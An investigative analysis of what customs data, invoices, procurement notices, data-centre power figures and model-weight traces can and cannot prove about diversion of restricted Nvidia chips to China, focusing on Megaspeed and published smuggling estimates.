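### One shipment to Malaysia

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces a customs entry from Megaspeed's first large wave of purchases. On 27 June 2024, Aivres Systems of San Jose, California, sent servers worth $25,416,423 by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The importer was Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The product description includes a server model number and the words "H800 80G MODULES", which identify the Nvidia chip inside.

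The entry is good evidence that H800 servers entered Malaysia, because the importer had to declare them to an authority that could open the crates. It does not record what happened to the servers afterwards. It lists Malaysia as the country of destination because this leg of the journey ended there, and the form has no field for the end user.

The entry also doesn't give the number of chips. Megaspeed's imports overall average about $34,000 per chip ($4.6 billion divided by 136,000), and at that price this shipment would contain roughly 750. The H800 was an older chip by then and may have cost less, in which case the shipment contained more.

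The customs code is little help in finding such shipments. The code on this entry begins 84718. When exports under that heading from Taiwan to Malaysia jumped in 2025, Tom's Hardware noted that codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Researchers therefore depend on the description, which the trader writes and which may be vague or cut off halfway, as it is here. A smuggler would also have good reason to leave out the word "Nvidia", so searching for chip names works best on companies that aren't hiding anything from customs.

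Two details in the entry look suspicious but don't prove much. Nvidia had made the H800 for the Chinese market, and selling it there had required a licence for eight months. A buyer in Malaysia might have bought leftover stock that Nvidia's partners could no longer sell in China, or might have planned to send the chips there anyway.

The Times also found that most of the chips came from the exporter Aivres, which the corporate-records company WireScreen identifies as the American subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese technology firm. The United States put Inspur on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. But legal experts told the Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California and sells as an American company.

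### How reporters reached $4.6 billion

Commercial data firms collect customs entries in bulk and sell access to them. A reporter searches for an importer's name, reads the product descriptions, works out which chips each server contains, and adds up the results. The total depends on which countries the data cover and which company names the reporter knows to look for.

The Times used the platform ImportGenius and found more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. Two months after that article, Bloomberg published a much higher total. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by another firm, Big Trade Data. The records showed at least $4.6 billion of hardware and 136,000 chips from Megaspeed's launch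 in 2023 to November 2025. More than half the chips were Blackwells.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*), which explains part of the difference between Bloomberg's total and the Times' figure. Without those chips, Bloomberg's total is still about $1.8 billion higher. Imports into Indonesia, or by Megaspeed companies other than Speedmatrix, could account for the rest.

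When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, citing a risk of diversion, the rule named seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Four of them (Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions) do not have "Megaspeed" in their names, and the rule lists "7Road International" as an alias of two others. A search for "Megaspeed" alone would have missed the June 2024 shipment.

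The November batch also shows why the date of a search matters. In October 2025 the Times reported that trade records showed no advanced Nvidia chips reaching Megaspeed since late July. That was a fair reading of the data available then, but $787 million worth arrived in November.

The same delivery is awkward for Nvidia, which put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia has described this as a ban on all sales and shipments. According to the customs data, Megaspeed still got Nvidia chips after the ban, but the data do not establish that Nvidia broke it. A server maker may have bought the chips from Nvidia earlier and sold them to Megaspeed inside its machines. To find out, investigators would need the exporter's name and its purchase records.

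### Who owned Megaspeed, and who paid?

The Times noted that Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that it was not, and that it had "no China shareholders".

Company registrations support Nvidia's position on Megaspeed's formal ownership. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, the Chinese gaming company 7Road sold Megaspeed, its Singapore subsidiary, to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days later.

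A share register lists the legal owner but does not show whether that person acts for someone else, who provides the money or who makes the decisions. Times reporters traced the shell company's registered address to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan. A personnel manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office told them that most of the directors were based in China and seldom visited. This is relevant to where the company had its headquarters, which is a separate legal test from who owned its shares. But it is one employee's account, and Megaspeed says it is a Singapore company that complies with US export controls.

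In a study published in September 2026, the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington research group, concluded only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China (C4ADS, 2026). Records can show more about 7Road, whose shareholders include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to the Times. But 7Road had sold the business before the large purchases began.

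Megaspeed's accounts showed $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online. The company later imported hardware worth about 800 times that amount without explaining where the money came from. The low cash balance does not prove that it has a hidden owner, because a young cloud company might borrow against its equipment, buy on credit or take payment in advance from a large customer.

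Megaspeed rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, at many of its sites in Southeast Asia, according to Cryptopolitan. Such rentals were generally lawful before the remote-access rule of November 2026. Having such a large customer could innocently explain why a small company like Megaspeed would order tens of thousands of chips. But the rentals could also become evidence against Megaspeed if investigators found that it had bought the chips on a Chinese company's behalf, which the Times says can make the arrangement unlawful.

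### What inspectors found

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in southern Malaysia to look into how much the company was buying. Three people familiar with the inspection told the Times that officials were concerned that Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. Boxed servers are easy to move, and some companies display their hardware to pass a check and then ship it elsewhere.

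Megaspeed had bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in the three months after the June shipments began. At the average price it paid, that would be about 30,000 chips. A new company would struggle to install so many so quickly, so it is not surprising that officials found some still packed in September. The inspection would have been more informative if they had recorded serial numbers and returned a few months later to check for the same machines. No public account mentions a list of serial numbers.

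US officials told Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia about their concerns. In October 2025 the Times reported that the officials suspected some of the chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. By then BIS agents had interviewed Alice Huang and, in June, made another check with Singaporean police. The two departments' joint statement gives no count of the chips they found.

The only published count comes from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, quotes Bloomberg's report that Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed-owned servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". The 50,000 gap comes from this count.

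Timing may explain part of the gap. The import total runs through November 2025, but Nvidia had announced the results of its visits by the middle of that month. If its staff made their count before the 17,544 GB300s arrived, the gap at the time was only about 32,500.

The figures for Blackwells are hard to reconcile. If more than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models. But according to Cryptopolitan, Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells. A count of 86,000 would therefore have to include around 80,000 older chips, more than Megaspeed is known to have imported. The customs data may have missed some older chips, since Bloomberg presented its total as a minimum. Alternatively, the "few thousand" may cover only Blackwells installed in data centres, with others in storage. Until Nvidia or the government publishes the count by model and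 site, the figure of 50,000 is best treated as approximate.

Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November 2025 it said that the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them after checking additional warehouses, but it would not say whether the number of stored chips matched the number still unaccounted for. Nvidia had also told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators. According to Stanciuc, two of the operators denied having any Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

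### Do Megaspeed's data centres have room for its imports?

A data centre can only run as many chips as it has electricity for, so outsiders who know how much power Megaspeed rented can test Nvidia's account without seeing the servers.

Leases are private, but part of one became known through a bank loan. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital owns, told its lenders in a letter that another tenant had taken over the 68.4 megawatts "earmarked" for Megaspeed in Malaysia. The site was Megaspeed's largest by far. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, based on people who knew its contents. Bridge had good reason to state the capacity correctly, because lenders rely on rents for repayment.

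Suppose each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. Then:

68,400 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts per chip = 45,600 chips

Subtracting these from the 136,000 imported leaves 90,400 with no known source of power. The remainder depends heavily on both the power assumption and the capacity at other sites:

| Total capacity available to Megaspeed | Chips left over at 1 kW each | At 1.5 kW | At 2 kW |
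|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4 MW (Bridge only) | 67,600 | 90,400 | 101,800 |
| 100 MW | 36,000 | 69,300 | 86,000 |
| 150 MW | None | 36,000 | 61,000 |
| 200 MW | None | 2,700 | 36,000 |

The right power figure depends on the mix of chips, but a large data centre in the same part of Malaysia provides a rough comparison. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that 473 megawatts there support a mix of H100s and B300s (a Blackwell model) with as much computing power as 584,000 H100s, or 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Figures in Epoch AI's smuggling study imply that one Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. If the Nusajaya site held only Blackwells of similar strength, each would use about 2 kilowatts before cooling. The H100s in the mix would lower the average power per chip.

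This suggests that 1.5 kilowatts may be too low for Megaspeed, which bought mostly Blackwells. But Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity at Nusajaya from assumptions about chip efficiency, so the comparison is between two estimates and uses no measurements of electricity consumption.

The lease's 68.4 megawatts may also exclude cooling, since many data centre contracts count only the power supplied to the computers and leave cooling to the operator. If so, and if cooling accounts for a fifth of the assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the site could run 57,000 chips and the remainder would fall to 79,000.

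The larger uncertainty is the capacity elsewhere. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 136,000 chips need 204 megawatts, so Megaspeed would have needed about 136 megawatts beyond the Bridge site. That averages 19 megawatts for each of the seven other operators that Nvidia said it had visited, or 27 megawatts excluding the two that denied holding any hardware. Neither average is implausible for a commercial tenant, but nobody has published the actual figures.

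Some of these other sites are known. DayOne, which operates the Nusajaya site, cut ties with Speedmatrix in December 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). The Times had already identified a building in Nusajaya Tech Park that hosted Megaspeed's equipment. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at DayOne's Nusajaya site as unknown. A third of the site's 473 megawatts would have been more than enough to power every unexplained chip at 1.5 kilowatts each, but there is no evidence that Megaspeed rented anywhere near that much. Baxtel's *Bridge DC*, an industry directory, also lists Megaspeed's own very large data centre project, the MSFusion campus in Johor.

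Chips in storage complicate the comparison further because they use no electricity. The 2024 inspectors saw boxed equipment, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had found hardware in warehouses. If chips were in storage, a shortage of power would show only that Megaspeed had bought them faster than it could plug them in. Megaspeed had a motive to buy quickly because a permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start on 15 May 2025. According to Cryptopolitan, the company completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before that date. The Trump administration later scrapped the system.

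If Megaspeed turned out to have 204 megawatts, it would also be a mistake to conclude that all its chips were there. That would prove only that it had room for them. The calculation is mainly useful for deciding what to ask: how much power Megaspeed rented at each site, from what date, and how much electricity it used. A warehouse full of Blackwells still idle after a year would also need an explanation, because the chips lose value quickly and Megaspeed had customers.

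Bloomberg found one hint of another location. In a 2024 Chinese-language presentation to investors, Megaspeed said it had built the largest cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner "in a specific area", which it did not name. Reporters then found a Chinese company that used the same branding and advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips. The advertisements suggest that somebody expected to have such chips in Shanghai, but they do not connect those chips to Megaspeed's imports. Megaspeed may also have exaggerated in the presentation to attract investors.

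Epoch AI includes the 50,000 chips in its list of suspected diversions, but its model appropriately allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Measured in computing power, Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of individual diversion cases, or nearly 40 per cent. Anyone who cites that total as smuggled chips is therefore relying partly on a discrepancy between two counts.

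In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census listing each chip's serial number and location would be far better evidence than a comparison of customs data with power figures, though Megaspeed is paying for the census.

### Shipments that continued to China

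Trade records can show diversion only if they include a second entry, in which the goods leave the country that imported them. C4ADS looked for such entries in its September 2026 study, *Covert Compute*, which combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and corporate data. The study found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

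These records come closer to proving diversion than anything published about Megaspeed, because they cover shipments into Chinese territory. But the shipments were small, worth $268,000 on average, or about the price of one eight-chip server at Megaspeed's average. If each held one such server, all 50 would contain roughly 400 chips, less than 1 per cent of the number missing from Nvidia's count.

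C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume because it counted only chips that the documents name. This is very likely right, since an exporter who writes "Nvidia H100" on a declaration for Hong Kong is either careless or unaware of the rules, and a more careful one would not show up in the data. But the size of the undercount is unknown, so the findings don't support any particular higher figure.

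An entry dated before 23 October 2023 might record a lawful sale if the chips were A800s or H800s. A shipment to Hong Kong may have continued to another country.

Trade records are least reliable for identifying the end user. In the Singapore fraud case that the Select Committee cited in its DeepSeek report, the seller received an end-user declaration that prosecutors say was false. Fortune (2025) cites a CNA report that one of the accused, a Chinese national, had named the end user as a company called "Luxuriate Your Life". If the allegation is correct, a server maker's files would contain complete and plausible paperwork naming the wrong company.

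### Tax invoices from inside China

Foreign customs data can't help trace a server once it is in China, but its sale there usually produces a tax invoice. Chinese sellers issue value-added tax invoices through the tax authority's system, and buyers use them to reclaim tax. Each invoice names both companies and lists the goods, quantity and price. It is therefore better evidence of a completed deal than an advertisement or a broker's claim.

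The best-known invoices cover about 300 servers sold by Sharetronic, a Chinese technology company. If each server held eight chips, as most of Nvidia's large AI servers do, that would be about 2,400 chips, more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Unlike the shipments in *Covert Compute*, one seller's invoices can therefore document a number of chips large enough to matter for training a leading model.

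The invoices do not establish that Sharetronic broke American law. They cover sales inside China and don't show who exported the servers, when the servers left the United States or Taiwan, or what the first buyer told the server maker. Selling restricted chips inside China is not a crime there. An invoice also doesn't prove that a sale took place. Chinese companies sometimes issue invoices for goods that never change hands, to claim tax refunds or inflate their sales, and a seller can later cancel an invoice by issuing a negative one. An investigator would want to match each invoice to a payment, a delivery note and, most importantly, the serial numbers on the machines.

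### What Chinese tenders reveal about chips

Chinese public bodies often advertise what they want to buy and later announce who won the contract. The notices sometimes openly mention restricted American chips, since buying them is legal in China.

*Covert Compute* uses contracts from universities and research institutes. Between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026, these organisations obtained at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan, or $1.7 million. A fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives four examples:

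| Buyer | Equipment | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute | Four A100s | Contract awarded |
| Shanghai Maritime University | Two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards | Tender, not yet awarded |
| Peking University Health Science Centre | Nvidia networking equipment, Dell storage and a Huawei server | Contract awarded |
| Minzu University of China | A facial-recognition server | Contract awarded |

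Only the first entry is clearly a purchase of restricted AI chips. Shanghai Maritime University had asked for chips but not yet chosen a supplier. Peking University's order involved controlled networking equipment, and the Minzu University entry does not name a chip. C4ADS found that buyers often put Nvidia chips into large orders with many other products, which makes the chips hard to spot. The suppliers tended to be regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised.

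A recent purchase of A100s does not prove a breach of export controls, because the chips may have been bought lawfully before the controls began in August 2022, then stored in a warehouse or resold from another data centre. The same doubt applies to the eight A100s that Harbin Institute of Technology, known for military research, bought in a Supermicro system in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. In 2024, Reuters found 11 little-known retailers that had supplied servers with restricted chips, but could not determine whether they had used stock from before the latest controls, the South China Morning Post reported. An award for Blackwells would be harder to explain as old stock, because Nvidia has never been able to ship them to China freely.

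*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) is the largest study of military purchasing. Costello, who works for WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Requests for the A100, H100, A800 and H800 continued after each round of controls. Some documents described servers containing American chips as Chinese, so a search for Nvidia's name would have missed them.

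The Wire China, reporting on the same research, counted 540 requests by military units and academies for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half were for A100s or A800s. The count covers requests, not chips or completed purchases. A unit may advertise the same requirement again after failing to find a supplier, and Costello's finding that the controls caused shortages suggests that some did fail. Requests for the A100 before August 2022 predate the controls on that chip, although other US rules already restricted some sales to military buyers.

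The buyer's name is sometimes concealed in official data, which The Wire China treats as a sign of a sensitive state-controlled organisation. That inference is reasonable when counting suspicious contracts, but it would not identify the end user in a criminal case.

Some military tenders ask for DeepSeek's models or for systems built on them. These tenders are evidence that the armed forces want to use the models, a point Moolenaar made in his January 2026 letter. They are not evidence that DeepSeek bought restricted chips or sold anything to the military, because a contractor can download a model free, without DeepSeek's involvement, and run it on chips from Huawei or another Chinese company. Even a tender that specified a DeepSeek model and eight H100s would only be evidence that the military unit wanted those chips, and would not show which chips DeepSeek had used to train the model.

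## What can these records not confirm?

No published evidence tracks an export-controlled chip from its sale to the training of a named Chinese model. The customs data on Megaspeed cover the start of that route, and the traces of Blackwell hardware in DeepSeek's V4 models cover the end, but no public evidence connects the two.

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China, by Epoch AI, is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s in total by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody can divide that total among developers, because the evidence behind it concerns smugglers and resellers, not their customers.

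### Seven facts an investigator would need

To show that a developer trained a particular model on unlawfully obtained chips, an investigator would have to establish all of these facts:

| Fact | Evidence that could prove it | Where public records usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sold the chip | Invoice with serial numbers | A customs entry with a value and a server model |
| It needed a licence on that date | Exact chip model, export date and destination | A chip name without the date of first sale |
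| It reached a particular site | Repeated inspections by serial number, or location verification | The first country of import |
| An operator ran it there | Maintenance records, network logs, electricity use | A lease or a job advertisement |
| The developer used it | Rental contract, payments, account logs | Press reports with unnamed sources |
| The developer trained the model on it | Training logs that identify the machines | The developer's own account, or traces of a chip type |
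| Someone knew the transfer was unlawful | Private messages, false declarations, testimony | Paperwork that looks genuine |

A case can be doubtful overall even when each fact in it looks well supported. If each fact were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. The chance is higher in real cases because the facts are not independent. For example, a chip that trained a model must have been sold to someone.

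Trade records are most useful for documenting sales. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an investigative group, used export data to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s worth a total of $642,060 and bound for two Chinese companies. This evidence is unusually good because it includes both the chip and a recipient in China. But the recipient on a shipping record may be a reseller or an assembler, so an investigator would still have to find the end user.

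A false description can hide a shipment completely. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers containing AI chips, declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another.

Even a genuine delivery proves little about where a chip is later. The Information's sources described a scheme that began with lawful deliveries to Southeast Asian data centres. According to The Decoder, after Nvidia or one of its partners had set up and checked the servers, dealers allegedly took them apart, misled customs about the parts and rebuilt the servers in China. If that account is right, the delivery and installation records would have been accurate, and an inspector who came in the first week would have found every chip in place.

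A rental contract can show who the customer was without showing which servers the customer used, because a cloud operator can move a customer's work from one server to another. To connect a model to particular chips, investigators would need logs from the operator or the developer.

Knowledge matters because the Justice Department prosecutes deliberate violations, although BIS can impose civil penalties for some violations without proving intent. Private messages are often the best evidence. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reported on messages about smuggling to China and Russia. Sellers have also told reporters that they use overseas shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security,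 a Washington think tank.)

A seller who relabels servers as toys probably knows that the shipment is illegal, but the relabeling doesn't show that Nvidia or the AI developer knew. The developer may have bought the servers from a dealer inside China, where selling them is legal.

For DeepSeek's V4 models, the public evidence supports two of the seven facts fairly well: the type of chip DeepSeek used, at least at the start of training, and the licence requirement for sending it to China. The seller, the site and the operator are unknown. For Megaspeed, the evidence covers the purchases, some of the sites and one large customer, Alibaba. Nobody has linked the chips missing from Nvidia's count to any model.

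### Why else might chips be missing?

A gap between imports and a physical count, such as Megaspeed's gap of about 50,000 chips, has several possible explanations besides diversion to China.

Storage is the simplest explanation, and Nvidia has said it found some of Megaspeed's hardware in warehouses. Some chips may also be at sites that outsiders don't know about. Data centre operators seldom name their tenants, and Malaysia has added capacity very quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. The article raised the question of whether Malaysia was becoming a centre for cloud computing or a route for smuggling. It could be both, and the export figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

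An owner could also have resold the chips somewhere other than China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (November 2026) identified several Chinese companies that claim to supply restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it has obtained such chips from Malaysia. These sales offers don't prove that any chips reached Russia, but they are a reason not to assume that every chip diverted from Malaysia ends up with a Chinese AI developer. A resale to another cloud company in Southeast Asia might have been legal.

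Duplicate entries could make the gap look larger than it is. Bloomberg's total for Megaspeed combines import records from Malaysia and Indonesia, so a server that moved between the two countries could be counted twice. A server that went abroad for repair and came back could also be counted twice. Customs data seldom include the serial numbers needed to identify duplicates. There is no public evidence that double counting happened on a large scale at Megaspeed.

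Lawful rental can explain how a Chinese developer trained a model on chips it could not import, but not why a chip is missing, because a rented chip stays in its rack. Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

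The capacity available abroad is large enough to matter. According to another Wall Street Journal report cited by Unemployment Labs, about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. That is about four times DePue's estimate for the five Chinese training runs he measured, which include those for both of DeepSeek's V4 models.

### How much can a model reveal about its chips?

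In 2025 the leaders of the Select Committee argued that DeepSeek's success pointed to loopholes in the controls. But a model's quality also depends on its training text, its engineers and what the developer has learned from other companies' models. A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them or running them for longer.

The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched the older Hopper generation of chips, while the newest from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell. Ant Group released a model that matched Hopper in August 2026 and one that matched Blackwell in October. Chinese developers were therefore releasing models that matched both generations at about the same time.

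A Chinese developer's use of foreign chips is also not suspicious in itself. According to CNAS, only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and whose hardware was known, were trained on Chinese chips. Many of the American chips used to train the others would have been legal when their owners bought them.

A published training cost is even less informative, because it is usually calculated from GPU-hours, which do not show how many chips were used, and an assumed rental price. Renting 2,500 Blackwells for 75 days at an assumed $4 an hour would cost $18 million, while buying them at DePue's figure of roughly $70,000 each would cost $175 million. A developer could truthfully publish the lower figure in either case, because one that bought its chips could still price their use at market rent.

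Many developers disclose nothing about their hardware. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40 per cent of top models. It also noted that DeepSeek, though widely reported to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, had not disclosed this in its model descriptions or technical reports.

The traces that DePue recovered from published weights are much better evidence, but they identify only the chip that generated a model's starting numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, is built on weights from the company's Hopper period but contains a small part that matches a Blackwell B200 or B300, so it would be misleading to describe the whole model as "trained on Blackwell".

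The evidence against an AMD chip also varies by model. For V4-Flash, DePue compared 377 values on which Nvidia and AMD hardware give different results. The model matched Nvidia on 363 of them and AMD on none, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026). The test was inconclusive for the other five models, so DePue relies on the argument that a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster of AMD chips in an unusual way.

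Researchers have also tried to identify chips from a model's answers. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with three small models running on Nvidia's H100, A100 and L4. But this method concerns the chip that runs the model for users, which may not be the one used to train it. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on Blackwells but serves it on H20s, so analysing K3's answers would at best reveal the H20s.

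### Official claims that outsiders cannot test

The unnamed official who in February 2026 accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips did not reveal the government's source, so outsiders cannot tell whether the claim came from an intercepted message, a company's records or an analyst's inference. The legal conclusion was also tentative. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the training "could represent a violation" of export controls.

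The Information cited six people for its account of smuggled chips at DeepSeek. If they all heard it from the same colleague or read the same document, their agreement adds little evidence. Readers cannot check whether anonymous sources got their information independently.

Owen reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, cited US intelligence sources in 2026 when he said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Because he is named, Congress can question him about the claim, but the intelligence is still secret.

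DePue's analysis later supported the officials' statements about the type of chip at both companies. That is a reason to take the officials more seriously, though the type was not very hard to predict, because leading developers have an obvious reason to want the best chips available.

The government's knowledge may also be incomplete. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials cannot know how China uses its computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. It offers only the hope that the United States secretly has a credible estimate of China's total.

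### Estimates of the total

Three figures appear often in the debate. They cover different periods and do not all measure the same thing.

| Source | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | April to July 2025 | Over $1 billion of chips | Published as a minimum |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips, equal to about 660,000 H100s | 211,000 to 1.09 million chips, equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s |

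An H100-equivalent compares a chip's speed at one kind of arithmetic with an H100's. Researchers can use it to add up different chip models, but it does not account for memory or how well the chips work in a cluster.

For its June 2025 estimate, CNAS modelled two kinds of smuggling: shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS chose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and based it on known cases where possible. It then used a computer to draw values from those ranges many times, which produced a spread of possible totals. CNAS calls the result a distribution of possible outcomes, not a sum of confirmed cases.

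As a separate check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that these data are "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can exaggerate, and several brokers may advertise the same servers.

The Financial Times figure of $1 billion came from reporting on China's resale market in the months after the H20 began to need a licence. Epoch AI converts it to about 24,000 chips, slightly more than half of them B200s. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of the sales. The figure is what buyers in China paid, and Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be one and a half to two times what manufacturers charge. Export records might therefore have listed the chips at $500 million to $670 million.

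### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on sales inside China. In theory, every smuggled chip should be included in both.

For the first, researchers collected allegations from indictments and the press, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. About half of that computing power comes from the case against several Supermicro employees, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. Most of the rest is the gap at Megaspeed. The researchers then adjusted the total in three steps:

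- They discounted each case for the chance that the chips never reached China. For Supermicro they assumed that between half and all did, and for Megaspeed between none and all 50,000.
- They assumed that about 80 per cent of what the sources alleged was accurate.
- They divided by the share of smuggling that they thought had come to light, with a central value of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent. (A note in the study gives 60 per cent as the upper end.)

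A simplified version shows how much depends on the last step. Taking the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000, and the 80 per cent adjustment reduces it to 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 |
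| 60 per cent | 255,000 |
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |

This is close to Epoch AI's full result for the supply side, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are detected about 25 per cent and 33 per cent of the time. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

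For the second estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold. Newspapers had found between 70 and 100 dealers, so the researchers assumed 38 to 150 for 2024 and widened the range to 20 to 200 for 2025. They estimated that most dealers sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. They then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, assuming that dealers handled about 82 per cent of the trade. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips, or 146,000 with the allowance.

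This estimate had a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. It acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the interval, because very high values pull the average up. The combined estimate's lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either original estimate.

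Five of the cases appear in both estimates, so the estimates are not independent, and the narrower interval is harder to justify. The sales reported by the Financial Times may also overlap with the Supermicro case, since Supermicro servers were popular with the dealers in that report.

### Are the totals too low or too high?

These figures may be too low, mainly because smugglers hide what they do, a limit that C4ADS acknowledged in its own count. Epoch AI notes that BIS had held shipments to the company in the Supermicro case long before the public heard about it, so there may be other secret investigations. The government also has limited resources for finding cases. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported schemes, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million.

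Official Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics also differ. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this pattern if sellers hid the servers from Malaysian customs but buyers declared them in China, where owning them is legal. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, the $3.2 billion difference would represent about 94,000 chips.

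Two countries' trade figures can also disagree when no smuggling has occurred. Malaysia may record a server sent through Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong, while China records it as an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. Still, the gap is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on smugglers' claims or a guess about how much smuggling is detected.

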